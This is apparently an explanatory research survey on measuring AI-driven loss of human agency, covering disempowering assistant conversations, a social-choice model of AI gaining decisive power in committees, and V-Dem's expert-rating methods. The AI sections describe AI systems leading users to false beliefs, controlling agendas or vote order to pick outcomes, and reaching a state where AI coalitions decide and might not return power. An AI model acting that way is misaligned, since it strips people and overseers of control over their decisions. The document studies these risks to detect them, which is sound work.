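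Or the people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 50 of 800 rated conversations are potentially disempowering, and the share rises from 5% to 6.25% although nobody is behaving differently. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations and suspect that several apply. Following the same users over time would at least remove the effect of changes in who leaves ratings.

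Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They gave a thumbs up much less often than average when they had acted on the AI's words in a way that didn't fit their values, which they often regretted. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, a company that used customer satisfaction as a sign of healthy judgment could see satisfaction rise while its users' judgment got worse.

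Companies also use such ratings to train AI, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They used 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

Other researchers test only the assistant. Sharma and colleagues describe HumanAgencyBench, a set of tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, as measuring how often an assistant's behaviour supports human agency. A test like this doesn't require access to private conversations, and a company could run it before releasing a product. But it can't measure what people do with the answers, and in the fractions trial by Liu and colleagues, people used the same assistant in very different ways.

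### Who can carry a vote?

Conversation records cover one person at a time, but committees, courts and boards make many important judgments. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose a way to track how much control people still have over these joint decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a common choice.

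Moon and Boudreaux's model is based on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever all its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a hospital committee of five doctors chooses scanning software by majority vote. Any three doctors can carry the vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three doctors. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could change these coalitions. In the first, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the hospital cut the committee to three doctors because software now did the preparatory work, any two of them could decide. In the second, AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. If two AI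 systems joined the five doctors as voting members, a decision would need four of the seven votes, so two doctors and both AI systems could outvote the other three doctors.

| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with no AI member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five doctors | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three doctors | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Five doctors, two AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Three doctors, two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |
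| Two doctors, three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 |

On the last committee, the three AI systems can win any vote without a doctor's support. If they are copies of one model and always agree, the doctors' votes no longer matter. The size of the minimal coalitions alone is a poor measure of the doctors' influence, because it rises from three to four when the first two AI systems join, even though the doctors lose influence.

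The third way is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people choose from. In the example of the five doctors, suppose the AI has no vote but cuts ten products to a shortlist of two. All five doctors would have preferred a product that it left out. That product can now be chosen only if the AI puts it on the list and three doctors vote for it. Every minimal coalition for that choice therefore includes the AI, although the minutes record five human votes. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three ways, because people would not know about the options they had lost.

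An AI system could steer the committee without hiding any option. Suppose five doctors are choosing among three products. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the committee first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends up with B. As long as the doctors vote sincerely, whoever knows their preferences and sets the order of the votes can choose the winner, and counting seats would not reveal this.

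Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A hospital would reach it if every decision required the agreement of only the same three AI systems. But a jury that must be unanimous also fits this description, since its only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors, so the end state is alarming only if the coalition includes few or no people. Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to return from such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The report therefore recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which amounts to testing how well an institution performs without AI.

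The three metrics describe who has the power to decide, but not how people form the preferences they vote on. If all five doctors consult the same assistant the evening before and vote as it suggests, the committee still has ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. For cases like this, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. But overrides may fall simply because the AI has improved, as with the radiologist's software. A better measure could build on Boudreaux's own habit of setting out his ideas before he asks a model anything, which he does because he expects to accept whatever it gives him. If the doctors recorded a provisional vote before they saw the AI's advice, the hospital could count how often the advice changed their minds and, later, how often the change was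 for the better. In June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### Figures for a whole society

Unlike a committee, an economy or a culture has no list of members or voting rule, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest statistics that might stand in for them. For the economy, they would measure the share of national income that goes to AI, separately from the shares of labour and capital. Labour's share in the United States has stayed at about 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content still comes mainly from people, how common and how deep relationships with AI have become, and how well AI can persuade people or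 invent ideologies. For politics, they would look at AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services, and at the complexity of legislation, a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. They also want to track how changes in one area affect another, for instance through AI's role in lobbying.

Data for some of these measures would be hard to collect. To decide whether AI "mainly" made the decision to merge two companies, a researcher would need to know what the directors did with the AI's memo. Other measures track changes that can have many causes besides AI, such as growth in the complexity of laws or a fall in labour's share of income. Laws can grow more complex, for example, because their drafters are closing loopholes.

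Two projects would bring such indicators together. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to monitor AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society. The AI Power Disparity Index, which so far exists only as a design, would compare the power that technology companies, governments, universities and the public have over one another. For each pair, it would record what resources one side has, how it can use them, which of the other's actions it can influence and how strongly, and what both sides lose in the process. Experts would settle the details by the Delphi method, answering questions in several anonymous rounds and seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds. If the index showed that companies had gained power over the public, that would not necessarily mean the public's judgment had worsened, because people can see clearly what is happening to them and still be unable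 to stop it.

A more basic objection applies to any measure of how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that many proposals don't separate empowering from disempowering uses. People who have AI write all their code may be getting more done. Similarly, two newspapers might each produce 80% of their articles with AI, but at one, reporters choose the stories, check the facts and reject a third of the drafts, while at the other, an editor approves every draft. Their adoption figures would be the same. Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction among the open research questions.

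The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given way to find out what the adoption figures mean. It also warns against equating power with having many options, since a remote control for the universe would be little use to someone who didn't know what the buttons did. People might therefore count as less empowered if they are less able to predict what a system will do. A hospital could test this by asking radiologists what they expect the software to mark on a scan before they run it.

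### Self-reports and planted errors

The easiest method is to ask people whether they depend on AI. One questionnaire went to 299 employees of British organisations that had introduced AI tools. Its four items covered matters such as deferring to AI output, feeling confident after only a brief review of it, and finding it hard to do tasks alone. Daily users reported the strongest signs of dependence. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79, which means that people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. This is evidence that the scale is reliable, but not that it measures dependence, since a brief review may be enough for a routine email. Because the employees answered only once, we also can't tell from the survey whether daily use caused the dependence or resulted from it.

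Self-reports are likely to miss the most important cases, in which people don't realize that their judgment has eroded. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs went on expressing those beliefs rather than regret. Similarly, a radiologist who has stopped noticing the software's mistakes will not know that she is missing them.

A panel study might ask her, but a hospital could find out by planting errors. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes the same test for anyone who may be rubber-stamping an AI's decisions. The test avoids the adoption problem because it works just as well where everybody uses AI all day. At the two newspapers, somebody could add invented quotations to the drafts, then see which newsroom removed them before publication.

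The test has to count false alarms too. Suppose two radiologists each review 200 of the software's reports, 20 of which contain planted errors. Both catch 18 of the 20 (90%), so a hospital that scored only the errors caught would rate them equally. But one also rejects 9 of the 180 correct reports (5%), and the other rejects 90 (50%). The first can clearly tell good reports from bad ones, while much of the second's apparent vigilance is distrust of the software.

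Detecting a slow decline this way takes many planted errors. If a radiologist catches 18 out of 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% at the usual significance level, a hospital would need nearly 700 planted errors before the fall and as many after it. It could reach those numbers by pooling results from many radiologists, but it would then be measuring the department rather than any one radiologist. Radiologists who knew that one report in ten contained a planted error would also probably read more carefully than on an ordinary day, when real errors are much rarer.

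A commenter on the post adds that testers will plant errors they expect and can easily define. If the software fails in a way no one has thought of, high scores on familiar errors would be falsely reassuring. The commenter also points out that oversight can fail after a reviewer has found the mistake. A radiologist may recognise a bad report but let it stand because she fears liability if she overrules the software and is wrong, or she may report the fault to a hospital that takes months to act. In either case, she could pass every test of her judgment without the patient being any better off.

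## How do democracy researchers turn expert opinions into scores?

V-Dem, the Gothenburg project whose ratings showed Turkey's steep decline, relies on experts to rate indicators such as freedom from political killings. A hospital can plant errors in its reports because it knows which reports are correct, but nobody has a list of correct answers for how free Cambodia was from political killings in 1965, and governments that kill their opponents often hide the killings. Following this indicator from questionnaire to published score shows which disagreements between experts V-Dem's statistical model can correct and how slow a decline it can register.

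### The question and the experts

V-Dem defines political killings as killings by the state or its agents, without due process of law, to eliminate political opponents. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, list the five answers from which an expert chooses for each year:

| Answer | Freedom from political killings | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not respected | Systematic killings, usually with top leaders' approval |
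| 1 | Weakly respected | Frequent killings that top leaders do little to prevent |
| 2 | Somewhat respected | Occasional killings, usually without leaders' approval |
| 3 | Mostly respected | A few isolated killings without leaders' approval |
| 4 | Fully respected | No killings |

Experts may interpret the wording differently, so one may choose "somewhat" where another would choose "mostly". Each answer also combines how often killings happen with how far leaders approve of them. If a president orders two murders a year, the frequency fits answer 3 but the president's role fits answer 0, so careful experts could disagree about which answer to choose.

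*Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes how V-Dem finds these experts. V-Dem groups its questions into surveys by theme and aims for at least five experts per country for each survey. It recruited 5.1 on average for the 2026 data. At least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem looks for documented expertise, usually an advanced degree or a record of publications, and turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. Three quarters of the experts have doctorates. They receive a small payment, work without consulting one another, and give their confidence in each rating on a scale from 1 to 100.

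V-Dem keeps its experts anonymous because in some countries taking part could endanger them or their relatives, and nobody can predict which other countries will become repressive. Governments also have reasons to influence the ratings, since international bodies use them. Outsiders can download the individual ratings without names, so they can compare an expert's answers with those of colleagues, but they can't check whether the expert was a good choice. V-Dem screens for suspicious patterns, such as an expert giving the same answer to every question when others report changes. It has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of its more than 5,000 experts.

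### From a perception to an answer

The model starts from the assumption that each country has a true level of freedom from political killings in each year, z, on a continuous scale. An expert has read some court records and missed others, so she perceives

ỹ = z + e

where ỹ is the perceived value and e is her error. She then has to turn ỹ into one of the five answers. Her thresholds are the points at which she moves from one answer to the next, and five answers need four thresholds. If they are −1, 0, 1 and 2, she answers 0 when she perceives a value below −1, 1 when it lies between −1 and 0, and so on up to 4 for anything above 2.

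Since her error varies, the model can only give the probability of each answer. The probability that she chooses category k is

F(γₖ − βz) − F(γₖ₋₁ − βz)

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the category's position counting from the bottom, so answer 0 is category 1 and answer 2 is category 3.
- β is her reliability, equal to 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of her errors. Small errors give a large β.
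- γₖ is the threshold at the top of category k, divided by σ, and γₖ₋₁ is the one at the bottom. The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit.
- F(x) is the probability that an error, measured in units of σ, is smaller than x. V-Dem uses the normal bell curve, for which F(0) is 0.5 and F(1) is about 0.84.

The first term is the probability that she perceives a value below the top of the category. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which the value she perceives is below the bottom.

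Suppose that z is 0.5 and that two experts both have a β of 1. The first has thresholds of −1, 0, 1 and 2, so she answers 2 with probability F(1 − 0.5) − F(0 − 0.5) = 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. The second is stricter and has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3. For him, the range from 0 to 1 corresponds to answer 1, so he answers 1 with the same probability.

| Expert's thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average answer |
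|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1, 2 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 2.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 31% | 38% | 24% | 6% | 1% | 1.1 |

Both experts assess the same country in the same year with equal care, but their answers differ by almost a full level on average. Political scientists call such systematic differences in how people use a scale "differential item functioning."

Reliability is separate, and depends on how large an expert's errors are. The first expert would answer 2 in 68% of cases if her errors were half as large, but in only 20% if they were twice as large. With the larger errors, all five answers would be about equally likely, so we would learn very little about the country from her rating.

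### Why a plain average misleads

Many expert surveys simply publish the average answer. If five lenient experts like the first rated one country and five strict experts like the second rated another, the averages would be about 2.0 and 1.1 even if the two countries were identical. Averages can also produce false trends within one country. A panel of three lenient experts and two strict ones would average about 1.6. If a lenient expert replaced one of the strict ones, the average would rise to about 1.8 even if the country hadn't changed. This is a problem for any measure meant to run for decades, because its experts will change over that time.

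The V-Dem model estimates thresholds and reliability from patterns of disagreement. An expert whose ratings are usually one level below her colleagues' but rise and fall with them probably has high thresholds. If her ratings rise and fall with little relation to theirs, the model assigns her a low β and gives her ratings less weight. The resulting score is roughly an average of what the experts seem to have perceived, weighted by their reliability. Most experts rate only one country, so to compare thresholds across countries, V-Dem also uses bridge coders, who rate a second country, and anchoring vignettes, which describe invented cases.

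A computer estimates everything at once by simulation. For each indicator, it saves 1,800 draws, each a set of plausible values for every country, period, threshold and β. The published score is the median of a country's 1,800 values. V-Dem also translates the score back to the original five levels. For example, if the model gives a country a 90% chance of belonging in category 4 and a 10% chance of belonging in category 3, the translated score is 3.9.

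Pemstein and colleagues use the Netherlands to show how much the model changes the results. When they used plain averages, the uncertainty around the scores was too large to distinguish the years of Nazi occupation from the rest of the period since 1900. The occupation stands out clearly when they use the model instead. This is one well-chosen example, and the answer was already known, but it shows that some of the apparent disagreement came from strict or careless raters rather than from doubt about the facts.

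The model estimates an expert's reliability from how well they agree with other experts, after allowing for differences in thresholds. If only one expert had seen the secret police files and rated the killings correctly, that expert could look unreliable. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model largely assumes experts have no biases other than differences in thresholds. Because it assumes experts are right on average, it cannot correct a mistake they all make, including a shared change in their standards.

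### What the model assumes in advance

Five ratings are too few to estimate this many quantities, so the model also needs priors. A prior describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the ratings, and it influences the estimates most where ratings are scarce.

The prior for β is a bell curve centred on 1 and cut off at zero. The cut-off builds in the assumption that no expert reads the scale upside down, giving higher ratings to countries with more killings. Pemstein and colleagues consider this assumption safe for people who know their country well. If an expert did misread the scale, the model could reduce her influence almost to nothing, but it could not reverse her answers to correct them.

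The model assumes that each expert's thresholds are close to the average for experts on the same country, and that this average is close to a world average. Both priors have a variance of 0.2, which Pemstein and colleagues chose after much experimentation and call somewhat arbitrary. The value is a compromise between letting experts differ without limit and assuming, as most expert surveys do, that they don't differ at all.

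The prior for z caused more trouble because the usual choice, a bell curve centred on zero for every country, pulls a country toward the middle of the scale when little connects its experts to those elsewhere. Several northern European countries had received perfect ratings for decades, yet their scores sometimes drifted toward the middle. The Dutch score fell in 2013 and 2014, the only period in which every expert agreed there had been no political killings. V-Dem now centres each country's prior on the average of that country's ratings, weighted by the experts' stated confidence and put on a standard scale.

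This solved the Dutch problem, but it brings back some of the weakness of plain averages. The model assumes that experts everywhere use the scale in the same way unless there is evidence that they don't. If a country's experts are all unusually strict and few of them have rated anything else, the score will still reflect much of their strictness.

### Stretches of years and sudden breaks

V-Dem's questionnaire lets experts drag one answer across many years. An expert who gives Sweden a 4 for every year since 1945 has probably made one judgment about the whole period rather than eighty separate ones. If the model counted each year separately, it would count one agreement among Sweden's experts as eighty and overestimate their reliability. It therefore treats any stretch in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably too cautious,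 since some experts may judge each decade separately, but they prefer to overstate the uncertainty.

The rule also means that such a stretch gets a single score. If freedom from political killings declined a little every year but no expert switched to a lower answer, the published line would be flat.

One possible remedy is to smooth the scores over time, since countries usually change little from one year to the next. Pemstein and colleagues tried this by building into the model an assumption that each year's value would be close to the previous year's. Every expert had put Germany in the lowest category during the Holocaust, but its high scores after the war pulled the estimates for those years upward. When they loosened the assumption for years with large shifts, they had to choose an arbitrary cutoff for "large". In some countries with few experts and generally low scores, one terrible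 year also pulled the preceding years into the lowest category, even where the experts had rated them higher.

More worrying for anyone studying slow erosion, the smoothed scores also drifted steadily up or down in periods when no expert had changed a rating. V-Dem stopped smoothing, but this meant it no longer pooled evidence from neighbouring years, which could have helped reveal a real slow decline.

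### From one indicator to an index

V-Dem's index of equality before the law and individual liberty has ten indicators, including freedom from political killings, access to justice, freedom from torture and freedom of religion. V-Dem combines them by factor analysis, which assumes that one underlying quantity drives all ten and estimates how closely each follows it. V-Dem (2026) reports that about 46% of the variation in the political killings indicator is unique to that indicator, compared with 26% for access to justice. By the usual formula for such scores, access to justice counts about twice as much as freedom from political killings.

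The next step averages this index with two others, which measure how well courts and legislatures constrain the government. The result is the liberal component, L. The Liberal Democracy Index then combines L with the Electoral Democracy Index, E:

0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The first two terms let strength in one area make up for weakness in the other. The product adds the most for countries that are strong in both areas. Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with an E of 0.5 and a perfect L scores exactly 0.5.

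The electoral index also mixes adding and multiplying. It multiplies because a universal right to vote is worth little if the government rigs elections. It adds because people without the vote are better off if they can still organise and read a free press, as in Switzerland before 1971, than if they can't, as in Italy under Mussolini. Coppedge and colleagues report that the official formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, so the choice of formula hardly affects how countries compare overall.

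The choice of formula can matter much more for a small decline. If all five parts of the electoral index start at 0.9 and the quality of elections falls to 0.8, the additive version falls by 0.025 and the multiplicative version by 0.066. Correlations across all countries and years mostly reflect large differences, such as that between Norway and North Korea, so they are of little use in judging which formula would detect the first signs of decline.

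Each step also reduces the effect of any single indicator. For a country with the United States' 2024 scores, a fall of 0.10 in the index of equality before the law would lower the Liberal Democracy Index by only about 0.02. Someone worried about political killings should look at the indicator for them, or at V-Dem's physical violence index, which combines that indicator only with freedom from torture.

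Disagreement among experts makes the indices more uncertain. V-Dem takes 600 draws of each indicator, runs a separate factor analysis on each set, and calculates the index's uncertainty from the spread of the results. Using only the medians would make the index look more certain than the ratings it is based on.

### When does a change count?

V-Dem publishes each score with a 68% interval, the narrowest range that contains 68% of the draws. The interval is wide when experts disagree or when there are few of them. As a rule of thumb, V-Dem calls a change between two years significant if their intervals don't overlap.

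This test is looser than it may sound. If two independent scores are equally uncertain and their intervals just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. Successive scores for one country are probably not independent, because many of the same experts rate both years and repeat their errors, so false alarms should be rarer than that. Pemstein and colleagues recommend using the draws to calculate the probability that a change occurred and its size.

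*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem's annual survey of the world, counts an aspect of democracy as having declined in a country only if the relevant index has fallen by at least 0.05 over ten years, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty intervals for the earlier and later scores do not overlap. The report's best estimate is that 87 countries were democracies at the end of 2025, but the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because some countries lie close to the dividing line.

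A sudden decline can pass these tests within a year. V-Dem reports that the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 on the Liberal Democracy Index, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score. This was by far the largest drop of any country that year. Freedom from political killings was among the indicators that had fallen significantly since 2023.

On the Electoral Democracy Index, the United States fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025, the largest drop of any country that year. The 2025 interval ran from 0.69 to 0.79. If the 2024 interval was equally wide, it ran from 0.79 to 0.89, so the two would just touch and the drop would only barely pass the overlap test.

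### How slow a decline can the method detect?

If a country's intervals are as wide as those for the United States, its score on the Liberal Democracy Index has to fall by about 0.11 before the old and new intervals stop overlapping. That takes 11 years for a country losing 0.01 a year, and 22 years for one losing 0.005. After ten years, the slower-declining country would have lost 0.05, enough to meet the size condition in the *Democracy Report*, but it would still fail the overlap test for another twelve years. When experts agree more closely, the intervals are narrower and it takes less time for them to stop overlapping.

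Some methods could miss a slow decline however long it lasted. Under the default settings in a V-Dem codebook, researchers looking for episodes of decline first find a year in which the Electoral Democracy Index falls by at least 0.01, and only then add up the total change. A country that lost 0.009 every year would be down by 0.18 after twenty years, but researchers using these settings would find no episode. They can lower the threshold, but then more random fluctuations will meet it.

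Having only five possible answers also limits how small a change experts can register. Suppose a country's true value falls by 0.05 a year and each expert's thresholds are one unit apart. An expert who made no errors would change her answer only once every twenty years. If all five experts had the same thresholds, they would all change in the same year, and the score might not move for a decade or more before that. If their thresholds were evenly staggered, one of them would change her answer every four years. The panel would then register smaller changes than any single expert could, so differences in strictness, which distort a plain average, can help a model that estimates them. Even so, one changed answer out of five would usually move the score by less than its uncertainty.

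Averaging over many countries makes smaller changes visible. Nord and colleagues report that the average country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and had fallen by 10% by 2025, or about 0.003 a year. The decline has been statistically significant, by a stricter 95% standard, since 2020, so it took eight years to detect even with nearly 180 countries. When Nord and colleagues weight countries by population, the peak comes in 2003 and the fall is 30%. The start date of the decline therefore depends partly on whether larger countries count for more.

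Those eight years were also calculated with hindsight. V-Dem re-estimates all past scores every year, and experts may change old ratings when they find better evidence. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different releases for this reason. The ratings for 2015 in the latest release may reflect things that experts learned only later, so anyone who wants to know how early the method would have given warning has to use the data as they stood at the time.

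Recruiting more experts would help, but slowly. Suppose every expert had a β of 1 and the model had each expert's exact perception as data. Under the formula Pemstein and colleagues give, the variance of a score would then be 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of experts, because the prior counts as an extra rater. With five experts the standard deviation would be 0.41, and halving it would take 23 experts. V-Dem already struggles to find five for some small countries. The calculation also assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same newspapers, the 18 extra experts would narrow the published interval without making the score much more accurate.

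## How are raters who know different cases put on one scale?

V-Dem's model estimates how strict an expert is by comparing them with colleagues who rate the same country. Most experts rate only one country, so the model can't directly compare their strictness with that of experts on other countries. If an expert on Norway gives higher ratings than an expert on Chad, Norway may be freer or its expert may be more lenient, and the ratings alone aren't enough to determine which.

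### One shared rater

These invented ratings use V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4:

| Expert | Norway | Chad |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | |
| Bashir | | 2 |

If Anna and Bashir are equally strict, the two countries are equally free. If Anna is two levels stricter than Bashir, Norway is two levels freer than Chad, and if Bashir is the stricter one, Chad is freer. Adding four more experts on each country wouldn't settle this, because everyone on the Norwegian panel might be strict, for instance because they judge Norway against its own best years.

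Now Clara, who knows both countries, gives Norway 3 and Chad 1. She is one level more lenient than Anna and one level stricter than Bashir, so Anna must be two levels stricter than Bashir. That is enough to work out the ratings they would have given each other's countries, shown here in brackets:

| Expert | Norway | Chad |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | (0) |
| Bashir | (4) | 2 |
| Clara | 3 | 1 |

Norway is two levels above Chad in every row, although the first two ratings were equal.

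The comparison between Chad and Norway now depends heavily on Clara. If she misjudges Chad by one level, Chad's whole panel moves by one level relative to Norway's. She also has to apply the same standard to both countries, but Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that a rater may use different thresholds for different countries. And if everyone gave Norway a 4 in every year, we could learn little from Clara's ratings of Norway about how strict she is compared with Anna, because 4 is the highest answer.

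Teachers who mark different students' papers have the same problem. According to *Bridging the Grade Gap*, having them mark some of the same papers can cut grading bias by more than half while adding less than 10% to their work. Any of these teachers can mark any paper, but few people know enough to rate both Norway and Chad. Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang (2015), in *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys*, therefore used simulations to explore how much overlap V-Dem needs between the countries its experts rate, and developed search algorithms for choosing the most useful overlaps.

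### Bridge coders and lateral coders

V-Dem calls people like Clara bridge coders. They rate a second country over a long period, usually from 1900 or 2005 to the present. Coppedge and colleagues count about 600 of them in one passage and about 700 in another. The 600 make up 12% of all experts and rate 2.5 countries each on average. At first, V-Dem encouraged bridge coders to choose countries with very distinctive histories, because an expert who has rated both good and terrible periods reveals more of her thresholds. It now asks them to rate countries that have few bridge coders.

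Lateral coders rate several extra countries for a single date, usually 1 January 2012. About 350 experts have done this, covering 5.5 countries on average. This takes much less time than bridge coding, but some lateral coders saw a country quite differently from its regular experts. The country's score could then jump in 2012 and return to normal in 2013 although nothing had happened there. The jumps were mostly smaller than the scores' uncertainty, but anyone looking at a graph for a gradual decline could have mistaken one for a real change.

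V-Dem now uses lateral ratings only to learn about the experts' thresholds and leaves those ratings out of the country's own score. Pemstein and colleagues admit that the model counts the regular experts' ratings for that year twice and discards opinions that should in principle have made the score more accurate. Coppedge and colleagues say that even with both kinds of coder, V-Dem has too little overlap to make countries fully comparable. Depending on the question, one to three countries have no link to the rest.

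Raters who know different periods also need some years in common. V-Dem's historical experts, who rate the years before 1900, also rate about twenty later years that the regular experts cover. Many of them rated those shared years higher than the regular experts did. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because most countries were less free in the nineteenth century, so 1910 looks better to someone who has just been rating 1850. V-Dem corrects for the average difference when it sets the model's starting assumptions for the older period, but small jumps in the scores often remain where one group takes over from the other.

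V-Dem used to ask new experts to rate only the years since 2005, and their standards seemed to differ from those of colleagues who had rated the whole century. Since the 2020 release, it has asked new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. Their ratings of recent years have since been closer to those of the long-serving experts, apparently because having to consider the earlier years changes how people rate recent ones.

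### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case that all raters score. Raters need no knowledge of a particular country to score it, so it can link raters who have no real case in common.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) used vignettes to compare citizens in China and Mexico. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, then did the same for invented people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to help and will probably win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

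The simplest correction replaces a person's rating of herself with its position among her ratings of the vignettes. She gets 1 if she rates herself below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between Moses and Jane, and so on up to 7 if above Alison. Suppose two people both answer "some say" about themselves, and both place themselves between Moses and Alison. The one who rates Jane above herself gets a 3, and the one who rates Jane below herself gets a 5.

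In the uncorrected answers, the 551 Mexican respondents reported less say in government than the 430 Chinese respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. Correcting the answers with the vignettes reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses, a character in the vignettes. King and colleagues had no exact measure of political influence to check the result, but the corrected order is much easier to believe.

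V-Dem's vignettes describe invented countries without naming a place or year, and the model treats each one as another case. V-Dem writes them to fall near the border between two answers, where a small difference in strictness changes which answer an expert chooses. Experts may decline to rate vignettes, though often nearly 80% of returning experts have agreed. Each expert usually sees vignettes for only about a fifth of the questions she has answered.

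Some vignettes fail because experts rank them in different orders. A strict expert and a lenient one should still agree on which of two invented countries is freer, so differences in strictness can't explain the disagreement. After each round, V-Dem writes new vignettes for questions where experts often disagree this way.

### Do raters read the same vignette?

King and colleagues base the method on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a person applies the same standard to the real case and the invented one. It fails if someone sets a higher standard for saying that she herself has "a lot of say" than for saying that Alison does. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the vignette in the same way, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think a vignette is about influence through elections and others think it is about personal connections.

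Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues, in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, tested the first assumption by asking people to describe and rate their own health, then having them rate vignettes in a later interview that actually described their own health. Someone who uses one standard throughout should give about the same rating both times. *Specification and testing of hierarchical ordered response models* offers statistical tests of both assumptions, separately and together, and applies them to people's ratings of their own pain.

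For V-Dem, *A Pilot Study using Anchoring Vignettes and the Rasch Probabilistic Model* (Vieira, 2024) examined how 142 experts had rated fourteen vignettes about political debate and public spending. Each vignette described a case near the top or bottom of its scale, and Vieira counted a rating as correct if it was one of the two answers the vignette was meant to fall between. On average, 70% of the experts rated a vignette correctly. On the hardest one, about how widely and independently the public debates policy, only 72 of the 142 did, and another 49 chose the next answer up. Vieira suggests the wording may be the cause, because the two neighbouring answers describe very similar situations.

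A "wrong" rating isn't necessarily a mistake. V-Dem uses vignettes because experts have different thresholds, and a lenient expert ought to choose the next answer up. But leniency is a weaker explanation for the 15 experts who put this vignette, written for the bottom of the scale, in one of the top two categories.

Vieira also found that experts from one continent did better on this vignette than their other ratings predicted, and experts from another did worse. Ratings of a single vignette can't show whether the second group is more lenient or understood the text differently. The model can correct for leniency, but if the group understood the text differently, the model will wrongly treat the difference as leniency and lower the scores of the real countries they rate.

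The problem may be small in some fields. *Anchoring the Experts* used vignettes in the 2010 Chapel Hill survey, in which experts place political parties on a left–right scale, and found only limited differences between countries. But political scientists have argued about left and right for generations and probably share an idea of what the words mean. People rating epistemic agency would lack that shared background, so this result is only weak evidence that their standards would match.

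### When opponents agree

"Bridging" has a second meaning in research on social media. On the social network X, a feature called Community Notes lets users write notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X's algorithm selects notes that raters who usually disagree with each other find helpful. If it selected the notes with the most votes, the larger political camp would win every time.

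The algorithm starts with a large and mostly empty table that has a row for each rater and a column for each note. It then predicts each rating as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The symbols have these meanings:

- r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating of note n by user u, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful.
- μ is the general level of all ratings.
- iᵤ is how generous the user is with every note.
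- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- iₙ is the approval the note gets beyond what viewpoint explains, and it decides whether X shows the note.

This is called matrix factorisation, because the last term approximates the table (a matrix) by multiplying one number per row by one number per column. The algorithm estimates viewpoints by finding the values that best predict the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. It also penalises large values, more heavily for the i terms than for the f terms, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible.

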